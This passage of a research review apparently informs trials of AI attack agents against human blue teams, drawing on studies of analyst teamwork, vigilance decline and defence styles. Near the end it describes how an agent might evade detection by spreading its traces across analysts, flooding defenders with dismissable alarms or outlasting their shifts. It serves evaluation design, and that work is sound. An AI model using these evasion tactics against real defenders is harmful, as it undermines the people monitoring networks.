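The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets for the detection scores. The maximum total score was 18, which is consistent with one point for each of the 12 copies of a shared attack and each of the six fragments.

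| Tool | Mentions of shared attacks | Mentions of fragments | Shared attacks detected (of 12) | Fragments detected (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 63% | 19% | 9.6 (2.1) | 1.8 (1.4) |
| Wiki | 67% | 17% | 11.0 (1.3) | 0.8 (1.0) |
| Visualisation | 50% | 30% | 10.5 (1.7) | 3.7 (2.4) |

Teams with the visualisation found about twice as many fragments as teams with slides (p = 0.04) and more than four times as many as teams with the wiki (p < 0.01). The wiki was no better than slides. Practice didn't help much either. Teams that used slides or the wiki spent a slightly larger share of their second discussion than of their first on shared attacks, but the change was not significant.

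Rajivan concludes that the visualisation reduced the bias without removing it. Measured against what even reading would produce, however, the visualisation removed all of the bias, because the teams spent half their mentions on shared attacks and slightly more than a quarter on fragments.

The larger problem is that the lines between cards revealed much of the answer. Rajivan entered them by hand from the scenario he had written, whereas a working tool would have to infer them from analysts' reports and would miss some and add false ones. The experiment also tested the lines, the fading and the hiding together, so it can't show whether fading or hiding had any effect. Even with the connections drawn on the screen, teams still missed more than a third of the fragments. Rajivan noticed that some participants clung to an early theory after teammates had explained why it was wrong, which may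 partly explain the misses.

A simpler remedy would be a rule that analysts read out all their observations before discussing any of them. At 30 seconds each, 24 observations would take 12 of the 25 minutes. Everyone would then hear every observation, although they might still fail to connect them. Rajivan didn't test such a rule, and it would be hard to follow in a SOC that receives thousands of alerts.

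The bias might be stronger among professionals than among these students, who had no reason to withhold anything. Rajivan reports that interviews and surveys with working analysts showed that employers often reward people for the attacks they detect individually, which encourages them to keep useful information to themselves. But professionals might also recognise a fragment as part of a familiar kind of intrusion and mention it at once.

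### Teams compared with groups

All of Rajivan's participants worked in teams of three, so his main experiment had no individual analysts to compare with the teams. Researchers still sometimes cite this work as evidence that teams outperform individuals. *Network Defense and Team Cognition* (Bradbury, 2016), for example, cites Rajivan's dissertation this way.

An experiment that Rajivan, Champion, Cooke and others published in 2013 comes closer. Participants used CyberCog, a simulated alert-analysis task, to classify 225 alerts as suspicious or benign in two 30-minute sessions. Some worked as a "team" and others as a "group". Teams and groups did equally well on easy alerts, but teams did significantly better on difficult ones. Neither Bradbury's summary nor Rajivan's gives the number of participants or the size of the teams' advantage.

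The two summaries also disagree about how teams differed from groups. Bradbury says that team members had different roles and group members all had the same one. Rajivan says that the researchers encouraged and rewarded some participants for working together and others for working individually, and that everyone could pass unfamiliar alerts to someone else. If Bradbury is right, the result favours dividing the work. If Rajivan is right, the result shows that rewards can change how well people of similar ability do on hard alerts, so organisers of a live trial should pay every blue team on the same terms. Nobody worked entirely alone in either version, so the experiment can't show how much better three analysts are than one.

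*Team-based cyber defense analysis* (Champion, Rajivan and colleagues, 2012) reports an earlier CyberCog study of workload. According to Bradbury, teams of three sorted 30 alerts in 30 minutes and then 144 alerts in 60 minutes, an increase from one alert a minute to 2.4. Accurate detection fell by 16% in the second session, and false alarms rose. The researchers attributed this partly to a lack of communication. But the busy session always came second, so the fall could also reflect tiredness. A heavy workload could also reduce both communication and accuracy without one causing the other.

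Competitions provide similar but equally loose evidence. According to Rajivan, a 2012 study he conducted with Jariwala, Champion and Cooke at the iCTF hacking contest found that communication and collaboration were important in explaining differences between teams. Malviya, Fink and colleagues (2011) found only a weak correlation between a measure of situational awareness and scores at the Pacific Rim collegiate defence competition. Awareness of events may matter less than what a team does about them, or the measure may have been poor.

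### Seven teams facing the same scripted attack

Bradbury timed how quickly teams dealt with an attack on a running network, which none of these laboratory experiments did. He recruited 21 people with knowledge of cyber security, mostly computer science graduate students, and formed seven teams of three. Each team defended a virtual company network with four servers and 33 other computers. One member watched the web server and wrote the team's reports, another watched the administration department's machines, and the third watched the sales department's.

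The teams faced four scripted attacks, with up to 30 minutes for each. The last was a denial-of-service attack on the web server that repeated the first. All seven teams recognised it, but they took very different amounts of time to submit a report:

| Team | Time to report | Attack resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 minutes | Yes |
| 1 | 12 minutes | No |
| 2 | 17 minutes | No |
| 4 | 30 minutes | Yes |
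| 5 | 30 minutes | Yes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | Yes |
| 6 | 32 minutes | Yes |

The slowest team took six times as long as the fastest, although the attack was the same. If one AI agent had faced Team 7 and an equally good agent had faced Team 6, the second agent would have looked far harder to catch.

However, these times include writing the report, and a team could have recognised the attack long before it finished. Team 7 said afterwards that it had wanted to be done with the experiment. Four teams took roughly the whole half hour, so the time limit may have hidden differences between them. Teams 1 and 2 reported early but hadn't resolved the attack, so ranking teams by speed would place them above four teams that had resolved it.

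Bradbury's scoring magnified these problems. He divided the points for recognising and resolving threats by the time taken, so Team 7 earned 64 of its 75 points in this one scenario. No other team scored more than 30 in all four scenarios combined.

Only one team recognised the second attack, and none recognised the third. Bradbury found that packet loss had delayed the evidence, typically by more than 30 minutes, so it did not reach the defenders in time. Organisers of a live trial who recorded these failures as misses would have mistaken a network fault for stealth by the attacker. They can avoid this by checking, for each run, when the attack's traces first became visible on the defenders' screens.

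The experiment can't show how much of the difference in times came from teamwork. Bradbury didn't measure individual skill, and software faults lost the background questionnaires of six teams. An experimenter rated each team's coordination and communication, but seven teams were too few to relate those ratings to performance.

### Self-regulation among Norwegian cyber cadets

Researchers connected with the Norwegian Defence Cyber Academy have studied a different obstacle to sharing information. An analyst may know that something is wrong and still fail to explain it to a commander with less technical knowledge. To avoid this, analysts using the researchers' "Orient, Locate, Bridge" model first notice their own state of mind and what they know, then work out what the listener knows and needs, and finally adapt the message. The first step requires *metacognition*, the ability to observe and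 judge one's own thinking.

*Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness* (Ask, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested some of the model's assumptions with 36 cadets in an annual exercise. The cadets investigated a network intrusion over three days in six teams of six. Two days before the exercise, the researchers recorded each cadet's resting heartbeat for seven minutes to estimate vagal tone, the influence of the vagus nerve on small variations between heartbeats. People with higher vagal tone tend to control their attention and emotions better.

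Cadets with higher vagal tone judged their own awareness of the situation more accurately, placed fewer communication demands on their teams and had more neutral moods. The researchers see this as support for the model, because earlier studies found that expert incident-response teams also make fewer communication demands than novices.

The cadets reported their mood, communication demands and awareness in daily questionnaires, and only the heart recording was a physical measurement. A cadet who reports few demands may communicate efficiently, or may not realise that a teammate needs something. In Rajivan's task, an analyst who says little because a fragment seems unimportant would also place few demands on the team, but the team would miss the attack.

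The results also describe individuals rather than teams. Ask and colleagues excluded four cadets, leaving 32 from six teams, and cadets in the same team shared events and teammates. The main results don't include how quickly each team detected the intrusion, and the researchers say future studies should test whether using the model improves communication and performance. They also summarise earlier cadet studies that linked metacognition and self-regulation to where cadets focused their attention, on a scale from technical detail to wider strategy. That focus may well matter for defence, but it doesn't directly measure whether cadets catch an attacker. For now, a heart-rate test would be a poor way to match blue teams.

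### Matching people without matching teams

Rajivan gave every team 25 minutes and didn't record when teams found each attack, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how much sooner a team would detect an attack if it discussed its fragments more.

Suppose a team mentions two descriptions a minute, in random order, and recognises a large attack once its members have mentioned all three of the attack's fragments. If fragments make up a share *s* of all mentions, each of the six fragments comes up *s*/3 times a minute on average. The average wait for all three is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ (*s*/3), or 5.5/*s* minutes.

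In the first mission, when all teams used slides, fragments made up 16.3% of mentions on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points between teams. A team one standard deviation above the average would need about 25 minutes to find a given attack, and would find it within the 25-minute limit about 60% of the time. A team one standard deviation below would need about 52 minutes, and would find it within the limit about 20% of the time.

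The model probably overestimates the lasting difference between teams, because some of the variation in *s* is due to chance in a single discussion. Even with *s* fixed, the faster team's detection time would have a standard deviation of about 16 minutes across attacks because of the random order in which people spoke. One run per team would therefore be weak evidence of which team was better at pooling clues.

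Rajivan's detection scores leave the same doubt, because their spread could arise without any stable differences between teams. Among teams that used slides in the second mission, the number of fragments found had a standard deviation of 1.4. If every team had the same 30% chance of finding each fragment, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.1. If teams always found either all three fragments of an attack or none, luck alone would produce 1.9. Each team completed two missions, but the published results don't show whether the same teams did well in both.

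There is better evidence that a team's result can change when its members' skill doesn't. Rajivan assigned teams to tools at random, so the three sets of teams should have had similar skill on average, yet some sets found far more fragments than others. Neither Rajivan nor Bradbury tested people individually beforehand, so their studies don't show how much teams with the same tools and equally skilled members would differ. Evidence from professional teams facing a live attacker is weaker still.

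How much pooling matters also depends on the attacker and the network. An AI agent that stays on one machine throughout its intrusion may leave all the evidence in front of one analyst. An agent that moves through parts of the network watched by different people creates a hidden profile, and it could make the problem worse by setting off a conspicuous alarm that everyone wants to discuss. A team of strong analysts who rarely talk might beat the first agent and lose to the second. Giving every defender the same view of the whole network removes much of this difficulty, but the results will then apply less well to organisations that divide the work.

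Organisers could measure what a team adds beyond its members' individual skill by testing each person alone, forming teams with equal average scores and running each team against several comparable attacks. They could then reshuffle the members and repeat the runs. If certain people's teams consistently did better or worse, better individual tests would help with matching. If the results depended on who worked with whom, the organisers would have to match whole teams on a practice intrusion and keep those teams together for the trial.

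## Fatigue over long shifts and exercises

Running the same team against several attacks takes hours, and its members may be more tired during the last attack than the first. Psychologists call a fall in detection over time spent watching the *vigilance decrement*. The Royal Air Force commissioned research on it around the Second World War because radar operators had begun to miss submarines after only half an hour at the screen. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes the test that the researcher Mackworth devised in response. People watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and reported the rare occasions when it took two steps at once. Their correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session.

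The review found only three simulated tasks built to study this decline in network defence, all connected with the US Air Force.

### Forty minutes at a simulated console

McIntire and colleagues (2013) ran the earliest of these experiments, with 20 military and civilian participants who each did four 40-minute sessions. According to Guidetti and colleagues, participants memorised three suspicious combinations of internet address and port number, then watched for them in a text display. Participants also watched a graph of network traffic and pressed a button whenever the line rose above a threshold. The task required no training in cyber defence.

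Only 5% of events were signals that participants had to report. Cole describes how the hit rate fell over the 40 minutes as participants' blinking slowed. She also distinguishes participants whose performance declined from those whose performance didn't, but she doesn't say how many were in each group or how far the hit rate fell. Some people in the second group may just have been lucky in the last ten minutes. A decline in the same people across all four sessions would be much better evidence of a lasting difference, but Cole doesn't report such a comparison.

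*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) reports enough detail to show how unevenly people's performance declined. Twenty-four volunteers from an air base and the surrounding area watched columns of internet addresses and port numbers for $45 each. Every few seconds, a new row appeared at the top and pushed the others down. If the new address and port exactly matched a pair already in the same column, participants had three seconds to press the space bar. They practised for 15 minutes with spoken feedback, then worked for 40 minutes without it.

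The display changed either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the changes contained a match. Six people worked under each of the four combinations. Average detection across all four combinations was 80%, 81% and 80% in the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. The standard deviations in the table were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Changes per minute and share with a match | Matches per person in ten minutes | Detected, first ten minutes | Detected, third ten minutes | Detected, last ten minutes | Standard deviation between people, first and last ten minutes |
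|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5% | 4 | 88% | 96% | 75% | 14 and 39 points |
| 16, 5% | 8 | 60% | 58% | 44% | 18 and 19 points |
| 8, 20% | 16 | 96% | 89% | 80% | 3 and 15 points |
| 16, 20% | 32 | 77% | 77% | 78% | 13 and 12 points |

The speed of the display mattered more than the time spent watching it. People detected 89% of matches on the slow display and 66% on the fast one, and in pilot tests people couldn't do the task effectively at 24 changes a minute or more. The overall decline over time was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the differences in decline between the four conditions were not, so the lack of any decline in the last row may be due to chance.

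### Unequal decline

In the first row of the table, each of the six people had only four matches to find in the last ten minutes. Only two sets of scores fit the published average and standard error. Either one person missed all four matches and everyone else caught at least three, or two people caught one each and the other four people caught all of theirs. The group had missed only one match in the previous ten minutes, so most of the 21-point drop came from one or two people.

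The third row shows a milder version of this. The standard deviation between people rose from 3 to 15 points, while chance alone would have raised it from about 5 to 10. In the second row, the average fell by 15 points between the third and last periods, but the spread stayed close to what chance would produce, so people may have declined by similar amounts. With six people in each condition, these patterns are only suggestive.

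If people do decline unequally, defenders who start a trial evenly matched won't stay that way. Whether the spread in skill widens or narrows depends on who declines most. Suppose sensitivity starts with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, as in the Cry Wolf alert experiment, and falls by ten points on average, with a standard deviation of ten points in the size of the fall. If the fall is uncorrelated with starting sensitivity, the final standard deviation is about 20 points. If weaker defenders tend to fall further, with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 24. If stronger defenders tend to fall further, with a correlation of the same size, it is about 15.

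Neither McIntire's experiment, as Cole and Guidetti describe it, nor Sawyer's shows which of these is right. Organisers could find out by scoring each defender separately for the early and late parts of a practice session, with enough attacks in each part that the scores don't depend mostly on luck.

### How far the laboratory tasks resemble defence

Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts for work similar to the task they studied. Their data don't fully support this, because they didn't test breaks or sessions longer than 40 minutes. Detection might have kept falling after 40 minutes, levelled off, or recovered.

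The three-second limit may also exaggerate the decline. A participant who noticed a match after four seconds got no credit, so some of the misses late in the task could have been slow responses. In a SOC, recognising an attack a few seconds late makes almost no difference. A trial with a strict deadline would count this slowing as a failure rather than as a slightly longer time to detection.

Cole objects that the researchers themselves turned cyber defence into a vigilance task. Software already does this matching, and analysts usually make quick checks and then investigate, rather than staring at a moving list. Sawyer and colleagues concede that software could find their matches, but argue that people have to do this work when an attack is too new for software to recognise. That would apply to a live trial in which an AI agent uses an unfamiliar method. But the analysts at the Eindhoven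 SOC spent their time opening logs and following up related alerts, and a more varied task might keep people alert for longer.

A newer experiment also found that performance doesn't always fall. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, used a task that was spread over three monitors and required some knowledge of security, such as how urgent different threats are. Performance improved over time in the version where every source of difficulty stayed at its maximum, and declined in the version where the difficulty rose from minimum to maximum.

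The improvement probably came from practice, which can outweigh fatigue when people are still learning a task. The decline in the second version is weak evidence of fatigue, because the task kept getting harder and even people who stayed fresh would have done worse. Live trials can have the same problem. An intruder who has spent six hours in a network usually has more access than at the start, and the defenders may do worse for that reason alone.

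### Seeing less or calling less

A tired analyst may miss more attacks because they have become worse at telling attacks from harmless events (a fall in d′), or because their threshold for calling something an attack has risen. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) argue in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* that a higher threshold explains the decline in performance on a general attention task. ("Sensitivity" in their title means d′, not the share of attacks recognised.) Sawyer's experiment can't settle the question for cyber monitoring, because participants raised false alarms less than 1% of the time and the researchers didn't analyse those false alarms.

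The two explanations predict different results in a trial. Suppose a fresh analyst recognises 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. If only the threshold rises and the analyst recognises 70% of attacks, the false-alarm rate should fall to about 2.5%. In a queue with 990 harmless events, that means 25 fewer false alarms to follow up, which saves about four hours at ten minutes each. The analyst misses more attacks but may deal with the rest sooner. If d′ has fallen instead, the analyst may miss more attacks without saving any time on false alarms.

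Organisers can look for this by counting both false alarms and missed attacks each hour. If correct detections and false alarms both fall, the more likely cause is that analysts need stronger evidence before they report something, and a reminder to report doubtful events might help as much as a rest. If correct detections fall while false alarms hold steady or rise, the analysts are probably getting worse at telling attacks from harmless activity.

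### Five hours of real operations

The review by Guidetti and colleagues cites a 2013 finding that active-duty cyber defenders worked 51 hours a week, or about 10.5 hours a day, with very few breaks. The best field evidence on how people feel during shifts this long comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), where Josiah Dykstra and Celeste Lyn Paul surveyed staff just before and just after real operations.

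Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* reports 361 surveys from 126 operators at four sites, collected over three to five weeks at each. The average operation lasted 5.12 hours, with a standard deviation of two hours. Operators rated their fatigue and frustration on 20-point scales and their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar burdens.

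Fatigue rose by 16% of the full scale and frustration by 12%. Paul and Dykstra's slides for *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations* show that average fatigue went from 6.2 to 9.5 and average frustration from 6.6 to 9.0. Relative to operators' starting levels, fatigue rose by about half and frustration by more than a third. Workload averaged 44.55 out of 100, lower than the 53.6 that Sawyer's volunteers reported after 40 minutes of matching addresses. A short, monotonous task can evidently feel as demanding as a long operation, though the two groups may have used the scale differently.

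Operators varied a lot in how much more tired they became. Fatigue rose by 3.3 points on average, and the published test statistic implies that the change had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, operators would have finished no more tired than they began in nearly a quarter of operations. Some of this variation must come from the operations themselves, since some were longer or harder than others. Many operators filled in the survey more than once, so further analysis could estimate how much comes from stable differences between people.

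Longer operations went with larger rises in fatigue (a correlation of 0.21) and frustration (0.36). According to the slides, the two "begin to compound after 5 hours", but comparing operations above and below five hours, which is close to the average length, is weak evidence of a change at that point. The longer operations would show larger rises even if fatigue grew at a constant rate.

None of this shows that tired operators detected less. In the survey, operators rated their own success, and their ratings had almost no relationship with the length of the operation (r = 0.03). Paul and Dykstra take this to mean that operators always manage to succeed. It could also mean that operators carried on until they had succeeded, or that they judged their own performance poorly. An analyst who misses an intrusion doesn't know about it and has no reason to give a lower rating. Paul's *Understanding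 Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* links the strain of this work to errors and decreased performance, but the only findings in its abstract are the same increases in fatigue, frustration and workload.

The operators also weren't all defenders. The survey covers "tactical" operations, in which people use cyber capabilities to achieve a specific effect on a network, and Dykstra and Paul's examples include attacking an organisation to test its security. They say that ordinary defensive work usually lacks serious time pressure unless an attack is in progress. In a live trial the blue team is under attack, so the survey may describe its work better than a normal day in a SOC.

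### Teams over an afternoon

Bradbury's experiment ended with a repeat of the first attack, which is an imperfect test of whether teams slow down. Bradbury doesn't list the times for the first attack, but his scoring formula implies that every team took roughly half an hour. On the repeat, three of the seven teams were much faster and the other four took about as long as before. Two teams that had failed to resolve the attack the first time now resolved it.

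These teams show no sign of tiring, but the test could easily have missed fatigue. They had already seen the attack, so practice could have hidden some of it. The half-hour limit also restricted how much slower anyone could get. The session lasted about four hours, but setup and training took much of that time, and no team spent more than about 125 minutes on the attacks.

The fastest team wanted to be finished, which suggests that boredom or tiredness can make a team look better when it is scored on speed. In a less familiar scenario, the same impatience could lead a team to submit the first plausible explanation and stop looking. Organisers should check whether later reports are as complete as earlier ones before they treat a short time as good defence.

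The CyberCog workload study is just as ambiguous, because its busier session always came second. The faster alerts in that session could explain the whole fall in accuracy, given how strongly display speed affected Sawyer's volunteers.

Longer exercises could supply better data. With the released records from the Czech exercise, a researcher could compare how quickly teams blocked attacks early and late in the six hours. A change in the average could reflect fatigue, the difficulty of the later attacks, or both. But all the teams faced the same schedule, so a widening gap between them would suggest that some had declined more than others. Still, a team that lost an important server in the first hour might do badly in the fifth because of that damage rather than fatigue.

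### Morning runs and afternoon runs

Suppose organisers test two attack agents against the same blue team, and always run agent A in the morning and agent B in the afternoon. If the team recognises 80% of attacks in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, it misses 20% of A's attacks and 30% of B's. B's attacks get past the defenders 50% more often, even though the two agents are equally good.

The difference can look even larger if the trial measures whether the agent goes completely unnoticed. If an intrusion leaves three traces and the team has an independent chance of recognising each one, the team misses all three 0.8% of the time in the morning and 2.7% in the afternoon. B would then seem more than three times as good at evading detection.

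A fall of ten points is about what Sawyer's volunteers showed, but that was after 40 minutes of continuous watching, and a blue team that had stopped for lunch might not decline at all. Defenders who are still learning the range in the morning may even do better in the afternoon, as participants did in the steady version of Guidetti's task, which would make B look worse than A. Repeating the trial on more days in the same order would reproduce either error and make the wrong result look more certain.

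The usual remedy is to have half the teams face A first and the other half face B first. This works on average over many teams, but with only a few, it can fail if some teams tire more than others. In this example, both teams miss 20% of attacks when fresh, but Team 1 tires badly and Team 2 doesn't tire at all.

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Agent A: misses 20% | Agent B: misses 40% |
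| Team 2 | Agent B: misses 20% | Agent A: misses 20% |

The teams miss 20% of A's attacks on average and 30% of B's, the same as if the organisers had never varied the order. If each team faces the agents in the opposite order on a second day, both averages become 25%. The second day creates another problem, because the teams will have learned something about both agents by then. Organisers could reduce this by changing the network and the agents' targets between days. They could also give each agent its own morning, if the teams are equally rested on both.

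### Agents that outlast the defenders

Time of day is a nuisance variable when the organisers choose it, but fatigue caused by how the agent works is part of the agent's effect. If a SOC works eight-hour shifts, a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on the Zero Energy range, would span at least two shifts, and a run of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would span at least six. The slower agent would face more defenders at the end of their shifts and more handovers where someone could forget to mention an odd event. But more people would also have a chance to notice the agent, so slowness could help or harm it.

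Pausing the slow run every few hours to rest the blue team would remove some of this effect. The trial would then show how the two agents do against fresh defenders, which is useful to know, but a real SOC can't pause an intruder. To estimate what would happen in practice, organisers should start both agents at the same time of day and let the defenders keep their normal shifts, breaks and handovers, because a single team that stays awake for 42 hours is as unrealistic as one that is always fresh.

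An agent could also wear defenders down deliberately. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which the attacker floods a network with events that trigger alarms but are easy for a person to dismiss. Real attacks become a smaller share of what the defenders see, and the pace of work rises. In their experiment, people detected 89% of matches when the display was slow and 20% of changes contained a match, but 56% when the display was fast and 5% of changes did. The number of real matches also differed, so the experiment didn't test flooding directly, but it suggests that an agent could gain a lot from it. An organiser who filtered out the harmless alarms to spare the blue team would remove one of the agent's methods.

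Some slow attacks may succeed even against defenders who aren't tired. In *Improving cyber attack detection through computer modeling* (2012), Dutt discusses a "patient" attacker who waits until the end to generate threats. He says the analyst then finds it harder to recall experiences that point to an attack, and so harder to detect it. Resting the defenders wouldn't remove this effect, though a written log of suspicious events might.

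To separate fatigue from the other advantages an agent gains by working slowly, organisers could record the alerts from the last hours of a long run and give them to rested teams of similar skill, along with the notes the original team had at that point. If the original team recognised 70% of the attacks among those alerts and the rested teams recognise 80%, fatigue probably made the original team miss about 10% of the attacks. If the rested teams also recognise only 70%, the agent's late traces were hard to spot even for rested teams. The comparison needs several teams on each side, because a single rested team might be better than the tired one.

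## Defence styles against two kinds of attacker

A blue team's result can also depend on how well its habits suit the attacker. A team that investigates everything before acting may do well against an intruder who wanders around the network and badly against one who goes straight to the target. Researchers have studied this mainly using simplified games in which many people play against the same computer-controlled attackers.

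### The Interactive Defense Game

The most detailed results are in Prebot, Du and Gonzalez's *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (2023). They built the browser-based Interactive Defense Game and recruited 120 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 12 players had both more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field.

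Players defend a manufacturing company's network of four computers and three servers, divided into three subnets (separate sections). The first subnet contains staff computers, the second contains servers that support the staff, and the third contains the operational server, which the attacker tries to reach in order to steal information and disrupt production. On each machine along the way, the attacker tries to gain an ordinary user's access and then an administrator's. Players lose points for machines on which the attacker has administrator access.

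At each step, the player sees a table showing the latest activity on each machine and how far the attacker is known to have got. The player then chooses one of four actions. *Monitor* covers the whole network, and *Analyze* examines one machine. *Remove* deletes malicious software from a machine, and *Restore* recovers the machine from a backup. The game does not advance until the player chooses, so players are not penalised for thinking slowly, and a fast attacker is one that needs few steps.

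One attacker, Beeline, knows the network and heads directly for the operational server. The other, Meander, has no prior knowledge and tries to gain administrator access to every machine in a subnet before moving on. The two behave alike for about the first eight steps. Each player practised briefly with both attackers, then played seven 25-step episodes against only one, so each attacker had its own set of defenders (*nested assignment*). Every episode started from the same position.

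### Losses to Beeline and Meander

Players lost more to Beeline on every measure. The table gives averages per episode, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.12 (50.73) | 34.76 (30.40) |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 (0.81) | 0.49 (0.52) |
| Steps taken to recover the server | 2.75 (3.55) | 1.31 (1.69) |
| Points lost by a defender who does nothing | 160 | 100 |

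The difference in points lost is statistically significant, F(1,117) = 8.44, p = 0.004, but the kind of attacker a player faced accounts for only about 6% of the variance in losses.

Beeline's advantage also disappears if losses are measured as a share of what a defender who does nothing would lose. Players lost 35% of that maximum to each attacker, with similar standard deviations (32% of the maximum for Beeline and 30% for Meander). So Beeline did more damage, but players prevented the same share of the possible damage from both. An organiser would therefore rank Beeline higher when measuring how much harm an agent can do, but would rank the two equal when measuring how well defenders cope.

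The paper labels the standard deviations only as "per episode", so they could describe either single episodes or each player's average over seven. The published statistics imply groups of 66 and 53 players. With groups of that size, F would be about 7.3 if the table's standard deviations, which pool to about 43 points, described players' averages. The published F is 8.44, which implies that the averages had a pooled standard deviation of about 40 points. The table therefore seems to describe single episodes.

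The two figures are close because the same players tended to do well or badly across episodes. If the differences between players had been due only to chance, averaging seven episodes would have cut the standard deviation from 43 points to about 16. The implied intraclass correlation is about 0.8, so most of the variance came from stable differences between players.

That is very high, and a live trial would probably produce a lower figure. Each player faced the same attacker seven times from the same position in one sitting, so a single misunderstanding could make them lose points in every episode. Effort probably matters too. *Monitor* is the only action that doesn't require selecting a machine, and a player who wanted to finish quickly could choose it 175 times in a row. That player would be extremely consistent, but their score would be a poor measure of their skill.

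### What practice changed

Beeline's advantage shrank over the episodes because players who faced it lost fewer points with practice, while losses to Meander did not change significantly. The two learning patterns also differed significantly from each other (p = 0.005), which is stronger evidence of a difference than a significant improvement in only one group. By the end, players facing Beeline performed about as well as those facing Meander, according to Prebot and colleagues.

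Disruptions of the operational server showed the same pattern. Recovery times did not improve significantly, so players seem to have learned to stop Beeline before it reached the server rather than to repair the damage sooner.

Prebot and colleagues attribute the improvement to Beeline's predictability. It takes a short, consistent route, so a player who remembers where it went last time can protect the next machine before it arrives. They also note that initial losses against Beeline were larger, which left more room for improvement. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

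Players might have improved against Meander too if they had continued. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compared the same 120 players with a computer model of human decision-making. The model stores each situation, the action it took and the result, then chooses the action that had the best results in similar situations. Forty simulated defenders played 2,000 episodes against each attacker. They also lost more to Beeline at first, but in the long run they improved against both attackers. The human results come from the original experiment, so they don't independently confirm that people find Beeline harder.

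In a live trial, the number of runs could therefore affect which AI agent looks stronger. An agent that always takes the same efficient route benefits fully from surprise if each blue team defends only once. If each team defends seven times, later runs partly measure how easily people can learn the route. An agent that varied its route between runs would presumably lose less of its advantage.

### Proactive, reactive and passive play

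Prebot and colleagues also classified what players did. They used the chosen action, the state of the network and the action's effect to assign each move to one of three styles:

| Style | Moves that count | Share against Beeline | Share against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Protecting a machine before the attacker compromises it, blocking a first attempt to disrupt the operational server, or repeating a successful action | 19% | 15% |
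| Reactive | Recovering a machine that the attacker has already compromised | 27% | 26% |
| Passive | Monitoring or analysing | 48% | 45% |

The scheme covered 91% of all moves. Passive play was the most common style against both attackers. Over the seven episodes, reactive moves became less common and proactive moves more common. The rise in proactive play was significant against Beeline but not against Meander, although the evidence that the rise differed between the two groups is weak (p = 0.045).

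Across both groups, players with a larger share of proactive moves lost fewer points (a rank correlation of 0.66), and players with a larger share of passive moves lost more (0.45). The share of reactive moves was not significantly related to losses. This may be because recovering a machine limits the damage, but players only need to do it after they have let the attacker in.

The correlation for proactive play is partly a result of the coding, because a move has to succeed to count as proactive. Suppose two players each protect the server they expect the attacker to target next. Only the player who guesses correctly is coded as proactive and saves points. A fairer test would classify moves by what the player knew when making them.

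Players with more background in cyber security lost more points (a rank correlation of 0.27). They also used *Analyze* more often (0.23), and Prebot and colleagues suggest that they focused on it too much. Both correlations are weak, and the players were online workers who reported their own experience. Still, the results suggest that a professional habit can be a disadvantage in some settings.

Careful investigation had little chance to help in this setting. According to Du and colleagues, the human experiment had no simulated employees using the network, although the underlying software can include them. The attacker caused all the suspicious activity, so players didn't need to tell attacks from ordinary work. Analysts at a real company do, and they can interrupt people's work by restoring a server unnecessarily. Players who remove software at the first sign of trouble would probably do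 worse there, and those who check first would probably do better.

### Random, conservative and adaptive attackers

An older and simpler experiment shows more clearly how an attacker can reward one defence style and punish another. For *Security under Uncertainty*, Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) recruited 927 Americans through Mechanical Turk to play 100 rounds against an automated opponent. In each round, the defender either watched the network or did nothing, and the attacker either hacked it or did nothing. Participants saw only an "opponent" and options labelled A and B, so the game tested how they learned about an adversary, not what they knew about security.

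The defender starts with 200 points. Watching gains three points on average if the attacker hacks and costs two if the attacker doesn't. Doing nothing costs ten points if the attacker hacks and nothing otherwise. Each participant faced one of three attackers:

- The *random* attacker hacks half the time, whatever the defender does.
- The *minimax* attacker, a conservative strategy from game theory, hacks at random in two rounds out of 15. At this rate, the defender loses an average of 1.33 points per round whether they watch or not.
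- The *adaptive* attacker predicts the defender's next move from how often they have watched so far, and chooses its best response. With these payoffs, it hacks whenever the defender has watched in fewer than two thirds of the rounds.

The best reply to the random attacker is to watch in every round. The adaptive attacker would respond by never hacking again, and the defender would lose two points a round for no benefit. The best reply to the adaptive attacker is to rest about every third round, timing the rests for when the attacker won't hack. The last two columns of the table give the expected final points for each rule, calculated from the payoffs.

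| Attacker | Participants' average (standard deviation) | Always watch | Rest about every third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 (125) | 250 | 63 |
| Minimax | 67 (35) | 67 | 67 |
| Adaptive | 132 (87) | 3 | 396 |

The adaptive attacker would do far more damage than the random one against a defender who always watched, but the opposite would be true against a defender who rested every third round. This defender-by-attacker interaction is strong enough to reverse the ranking of the attackers, and neither defence rule is better in general.

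The ranking of the attackers also depends on the measure. On average, participants scored lowest against the minimax attacker, so it did the most damage, but no one could expect to score higher against it. They finished an average of 94 points below the best possible result against the random attacker and 264 below it against the adaptive one. Moisan and Gonzalez call the adaptive attacker more challenging than the random one because they emphasise how hard it was to play well.

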